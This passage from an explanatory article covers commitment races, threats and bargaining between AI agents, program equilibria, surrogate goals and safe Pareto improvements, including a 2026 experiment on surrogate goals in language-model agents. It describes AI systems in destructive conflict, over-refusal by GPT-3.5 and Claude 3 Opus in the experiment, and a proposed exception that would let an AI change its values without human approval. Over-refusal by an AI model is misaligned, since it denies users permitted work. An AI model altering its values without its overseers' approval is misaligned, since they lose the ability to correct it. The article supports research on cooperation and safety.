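The risk would disappear if nearly all capable agents refused unfair demands and agreed about what is fair. DiGiovanni sees little reason to count on this. Agents may have to bargain over high stakes long before they reach their peak capability. Two agents may also accept the same decision theory but model the situation differently. How well a bargaining method works depends on whom you bargain with, so agents with different histories may learn different methods.

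DiGiovanni argues that very intelligent agents could end up in wasteful conflict, because a gamble can be reasonable beforehand even if everyone who loses it regrets it. An agent that cares little about the damage conflict does, or is confident that others will back down, may think a high demand is worth the risk. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one.

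Yudkowsky has also suggested how rivals with different ideas of fairness could reach a deal. Each makes a series of offers that are increasingly bad for itself and also slightly worse for the other side, until they agree. Neither gains by starting with a larger demand, and although the deal wastes some value, it is better than a fight. DiGiovanni objects that an aggressive AI system might refuse to take part if it is confident that its rival will back down anyway. If it agreed to the procedure, the rival would have less to fear from a disagreement and might demand more. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the aggressive system had refused, which may be hard.

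When a commenter suggested leaving such problems to the AI systems themselves, DiGiovanni answered that the first systems to face a commitment race may not be good at handling one. People might also build bad commitments into them before anyone understands the risks.

### Would updatelessness help?

One hope is that an updateless agent doesn't need to commit early, because it can work out later what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. This requires an account of what the agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its past self never considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose one in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). Unlike a "closed-minded" agent, which sticks to its old plan, an "open-minded" agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, and then follows the plan that would have been best given that probability.

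One example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first. She initially knows of only one kind of predictor, which swerves if it predicts that she will dare regardless, so she plans to dare regardless. Then the predictor dares. Alice now realizes that some predictors may be "crazy" and dare whatever she does. If she is closed-minded, she sticks to her plan to dare and crashes.

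Suppose she is open-minded and decides that she should have given crazy predictors a probability of p. With the payoffs above, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p, because she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one. Swerving when she sees the predictor dare has an expected payoff of −1, because a normal predictor would foresee this and dare too. She should therefore swerve if p is more than 10%.

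However, a normal predictor can now exploit her. By daring, it makes her think of crazy predictors, so she swerves and gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the plan that looks best given its new awareness and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would accept some exploitation, because an agent that refuses ever to be exploited will sometimes have to crash into a crazy predictor.

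Open-mindedness could help A and B if they clashed only because one of them had never thought of the other's standard of fairness. But it doesn't remove their reason to avoid learning each other's demands. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who both avoid this information are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. With the payoffs in the table, a driver should dare if she thinks the chance that the other will dare is below 1 in 19, or about 5%. If both drivers start out believing the chance is 4%, both dare and they crash.

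Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updatelessness, argued in 2024 that the difficulty comes from a trade-off. Learning helps an agent to act well, but if its actions depend on what it learns about a rival, the rival can use this to steer it. The agent can't avoid this by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use, since that decision would depend on everything it had learned. The best balance depends on the agent's early beliefs about whom it will meet. Soto therefore thought it unlikely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they could easily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

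Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to information in the way its past self would have wanted. This protects the agent from being harmed by what it learns after choosing a policy, but not from choosing a bad policy in the first place. For example, if two drivers in a game of Chicken have each adopted the policy of driving straight regardless of what they see, they will crash even if both see it coming.

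### Delays and blindfolds

Another approach is to change how agents make commitments. Under the boomerang protocol, which came out of a research training programme, agents would register their commitments on a shared system such as a blockchain, and each commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay of, say, one minute. Suppose Alice commits to daring one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has heard of her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, each must submit a sealed decision to keep or revoke the commitment before it becomes binding. Only Bob, who committed later, may make his decision depend on hers. He chooses to revoke his commitment if Alice keeps hers, and she does, so he swerves.

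This would prevent some crashes caused by slow communication. But Alice would still win by registering one second earlier, so agents would still have a reason to rush. The protocol also requires them to stop making binding commitments anywhere else, and an agent that expects to win the race has little reason to agree. Its author considers this the hardest part of the proposal. The protocol can't help agents who share no system at all, such as the distant civilisations of ECL.

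Agents could also refuse to look at one another's commitments. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that if B wears a blindfold, A gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is also a kind of commitment, to act on whatever B already believes.

An April 2025 forum post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), builds a solution on the same idea. It argues that agents aren't really under time pressure, because each can think for almost as long as it likes, provided it commits before simulating the other. Neither will see the other's demand in time to give in to it, so both have reason to ask for about half.

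Small misjudgements needn't be disastrous either. Suppose each side asks for 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each ends up with 47%. If A and B applied the same rule to their 20 units, A would keep 6.7 and B 3.3, so they would lose half of the resource instead of all of it.

The author soon became less confident, and by 13 April put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately enough to be influenced by it. On 16 April the author described a possibly fatal flaw. A rival might bind itself to an extreme demand without any idea of how an agent would respond. The agent might as well give in, since its willingness to give in did not influence the rival and so won't create more rivals like it. But if other agents reason in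 the same way, those who bind themselves early and in ignorance will win, and the race starts again. The author still thinks the rule for destroying pie could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

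## How could AI systems bargain without disaster?

Commitment races are one of several ways capable agents could end up in destructive conflict. In December 2019 Jesse Clifton, then a researcher in the group, published a research agenda on cooperation, conflict and transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to transform society. It covers failures of cooperation, such as wars and threats that are carried out, which can leave everyone worse off than a deal would have. Clifton was most concerned about threats against altruistic values, which he thought might be among the largest sources of future suffering.

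### Why capable agents might fight

War usually destroys things that both sides want, so there should be some peaceful deal that both prefer. In a later overview of research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton listed five reasons why intelligent agents might miss it:

- They have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to exaggerate.
- They can't credibly commit to keeping an agreement.
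- They misread what others do, and punish betrayals that never happened.
- They have already made incompatible commitments.
- They don't care about finding a deal, or they want to do harm.

Only the last of these requires an AI system with bad goals. The others could affect systems that serve their owners faithfully.

Suppose two sides dispute 100 units of a resource, a war would cost each of them 10, and each thinks it has a 65% chance of winning everything. Each then expects 55 from fighting, and no division of the 100 units gives both sides that much. If they disagree because each is keeping secrets, sharing them might help. But if they started from different assumptions, or priors, they may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. They may also agree on all the facts but use different standards for an acceptable deal, such as rival ideas of fairness.

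Clifton reports that the second kind of mismatch already appears in simple learning systems. When researchers trained agents separately with an algorithm called LOLA, the agents cooperated in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They often failed to cooperate in a game where both players want to go to the same concert but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

*When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) defines conflict as costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. This separates two worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI): highly capable systems might fail to avoid conflict that is costly to them, or they might fight because the conflict isn't very costly to them, even if it is terrible for people. The introduction to the same Center on Long-Term Risk series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*,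 notes that credible commitments and disclosure can prevent some conflicts, but can't by themselves resolve incompatible demands or remove a preference for conflict. Even where these methods would help, they may be too hard to compute, or too risky to adopt while several AI systems are competing for power.

### Programs that read one another

AI systems might make their commitments credible by showing one another their code. A program game is a simple model of this, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. Oesterheld explains the idea in a podcast interview, Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player either takes $1 or gives the other player $3. Ordinarily both take the $1. But each could submit a program that gives the $3 if the other program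 is an exact copy of it, and otherwise takes the $1. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, so both can receive $3.

This solution is fragile. If one player adds a space to the code, or writes the same rule in different words, the programs no longer match and both players defect.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that responds to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

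When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, and so on. But at every level the program has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating anything, which ends the chain. If ε is 5%, the average chain has 20 levels, and only about 0.6% of chains have more than 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one above it copies that move, and so on up to the top, so both players always cooperate.

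You earn less by defecting against this program than by cooperating with it. Suppose your program cooperates with probability c. It does the same in the simulation, so if ε is 5%, the other program cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c. You can expect three times that in dollars from the other player, plus 1 − c dollars from the times you take the dollar yourself, for a total of 1.15 + 1.85c. You can therefore expect $3 if you always cooperate and $1.15 if you always defect.

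Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. He shows how to convert other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove that programs that rely on simulation can't achieve the full range of outcomes possible in program games unless they share a source of random numbers. An alternative is a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, but Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that such proofs may be impossible to find when the opponent is a large neural network.

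Reading a player's program doesn't reveal the player's private information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an AAAI 2023 paper that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its publications, Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton let agents disclose such information on the condition that others have committed to respond in a certain way. Suppose an army can prove its strength only by showing the enemy where its defences are weak. This would be foolish if the enemy could then attack the weak spot, but safe if the enemy's program is bound to settle. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, agents with this ability can reach deals that waste nothing, sometimes even where unconditional disclosure would fail.

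None of this determines which deal agents should choose. In Chicken, two programs could agree to toss a coin to decide which one swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will accept.

### Deflecting threats

In unpublished work in 2016, Oesterheld suggested a way to make failed bargaining less harmful without deciding who should get what. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Tobias Baumann published the first account of the idea in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals". Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

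A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an agent so that threats target that goal instead of what the person cares about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells the AI agent that makes decisions for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original one, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob loses nothing.

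Alice has no reason to object, because she is no worse off. Bob doesn't need to work out how strong his position is, which he would have to do if he wanted to pay her to leave him alone. But Alice must believe that the agent has the new goal. And because she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, Bob may want to make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

A surrogate goal should be unrelated to the agent's original goals. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann points out that if the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would target the agent's life and its surrogate goal at once. Even if the goals are unrelated, someone who wants to make the largest possible threat might threaten both.

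Private information causes another difficulty. Baumann explains in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. If a harmless threat seems less likely to work, the threatener will keep making the harmful one. If the target makes the harmless threat more attractive as a precaution, it may face more threats than before.

### Safe Pareto improvements

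Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021) generalized the idea of surrogate goals. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each leaves the decision to a delegate whose judgement it trusts more than its own. A delegate can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Raising an army is therefore better whatever the other side does, so by default both delegates raise one.

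The countries can instead tell their delegates to raise no army, but to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were a war. They could do this by paying the delegates according to the middle column below. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the delegates act on without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
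| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country makes the instruction to its delegate conditional on the other country giving a matching one. If the other doesn't, the delegate raises an army and demands the desert, so neither country gains by cheating.

The improvement is safe if delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. The delegates see the same numbers with or without armies, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that when both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −3. The countries don't need to know how likely this is. In one equilibrium of the game, each delegate demands the desert a quarter of the time, so there is a war one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1.

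Without the assumption, the new instructions could make a country worse off. Suppose both delegates would have refrained if they had armies, but Alice becomes bolder when she knows there can't be a real war. She demands the desert, and Bobbesia gets 0 instead of 1.

An SPI of this kind requires a safer set of actions that preserves the structure of the original game, and many games have none. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, make SPIs possible in more games by having players play a "token game", for example by writing their moves on paper, and commit to real actions and payments that depend on the result. In one version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, and if only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. The token game turns every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5, so a crash gives each driver −2, and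 if only one dares, that driver still gets 5 and the other gets 3. Since each player's payoffs keep the same relative spacing, the players should choose as they would have before. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld find SPIs much more often with payments than earlier methods did.

### Would people make the same demands?

Vojta Kovarik argued in 2021 that SPIs may fail because people will know about them. Even if a delegate plays both versions of a game the same way, its owner may choose a more aggressive delegate once conflict is less harmful.

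He gives the example of a merchant whose caravan meets bandits. If the bandits have real weapons, the merchant gets 3 if the caravan gives in and −2 if it resists. Suppose the caravan has promised to respond to toy weapons as it would to real ones. Against bandits with toy weapons, the merchant gets 4 if it gives in and 9 if it resists. Once 90% of bandits have switched to toys, caravans that always give in earn 3.9 on average, while those that always resist earn 7.9. Merchants then have a reason to send caravans that always resist, and bandits who foresee this will keep their real weapons. The shift towards resisting can happen without anyone planning it, because merchants with bolder caravans will do better than the others.

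Oesterheld replied that he and Conitzer knew about this condition and that it is often realistic. If an agent changes its goals at once, the new goals guide all its later decisions. Two people in a dispute could also sign contracts to pay their lawyers according to the modified payoffs. A client might beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore her. Oesterheld granted that she might hire a more aggressive lawyer in the first place. He also agreed that it would be a problem if someone planning to use surrogate goals in 20 years made many decisions differently in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems.

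Another commenter suggested that the caravan should commit to whatever policy it would have chosen if only real weapons existed. Kovarik agreed that this would solve the problem but couldn't see how people would make such a commitment, since a world without SPIs might be very different from ours. He thought the commitment was more realistic for a very powerful AI system. The objection is therefore strongest when people and companies keep adjusting their AI systems over many years, and weakest in a single isolated negotiation.

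### Agreeing on a fallback

Agents might also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, and so face a new bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution called renegotiation. Each program first makes its usual demand. If the demands conflict and both programs are willing to renegotiate, each proposes outcomes that would be better for both than the conflict, and they accept one that both have proposed. For example, they might agree to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

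They prove that, under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to take part, and none ends up worse off than if it had given in completely. Without renegotiation, the two agents who demand 13.3 (A) and 10 (B) of the same 20 units both get nothing. If A gave in to B's demand, it would get 10, and if B gave in to A's, it would get 6.7. With renegotiation, they can fall back on these amounts, which wastes 3.3 units instead of all 20. A gains nothing in this conflict by demanding more. If it demanded 15, B's share would fall to 5, but A would still get 10.

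The proof assumes that agents commit at the same time, without seeing each other's commitments. It also assumes that they can check how the other agent's program would have behaved if they had submitted a different program themselves. Finally, an agent must not expect its own willingness to renegotiate to make others refuse renegotiation and bargain harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying whether the result holds without these assumptions. It has also found that one of the paper's algorithms offers the fallback too freely, which invites exploitation.

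### A surrogate goal for language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published a test of whether agents based on language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and a version in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money instead. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant owner's business unless he buys a listing in its directory, and in the alternative version it threatens to burn its own money. The researchers wanted the agents to give in to the money-burning threats exactly as often as they had originally given in to the harmful ones.

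They compared four methods:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- Three steps: the model first decides whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version. Each step is a separate conversation, so the model doesn't know at the end that the original threat was harmless.
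- Three steps with fine-tuning: they also trained the model to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses and estimated the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting was much worse.

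The researchers also checked for side effects, because an agent that cares about burning money might try to prevent it even when nobody is threatening it. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Prompting changed it by slightly over 5 points if the model reasoned step by step, and by more than 10 if it didn't. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, mainly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't lower GPT-4's. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method overall.

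The experiment was easier than real bargaining in several ways. The agents could only give in or refuse, and every harmful threat had an obvious harmless equivalent. In early trials some models never gave in, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts to produce sensible behaviour that could be copied. The models were also old. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024 with GPT-3.5, which refused so many of the rewriting tasks that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably follow the steps more reliably, but that would not answer Kovarik's objection, because the experiment didn't include owners who could choose more aggressive agents.

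### What could still prevent adoption

The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on SPIs in April 2026. It expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without any help, but worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. The agenda has three parts:

- Testing whether AI models recommend commitments that would make SPIs impossible, or overlook SPIs where they would clearly help.
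- Studying when agents would choose SPIs, and persuading AI companies to keep the option open where this is cheap.
- Preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants. The group has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs.

A sensible safety rule that forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval could also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. If a war between AI systems killed everyone, nobody would be left to give the surviving system approval. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone.

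Agents may also refuse an SPI because they suspect that it has raised the other side's demands. One possible safeguard is "participation independence", which requires an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. Meeting Kovarik's objection requires a stricter condition, which the agenda calls "foreknowledge independence". Under this condition, the agent must demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of an SPI to soften a conflict.

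The group hasn't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, agents may need to adopt surrogate goals before they make any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against that goal, so it has a reason not to demand too much, which it would lack if it set its demands first, knowing that a successor with the surrogate goal would face the threats. Agents that wait to learn more could then lose the chance to use surrogate goals, even though waiting would help them avoid a commitment race.
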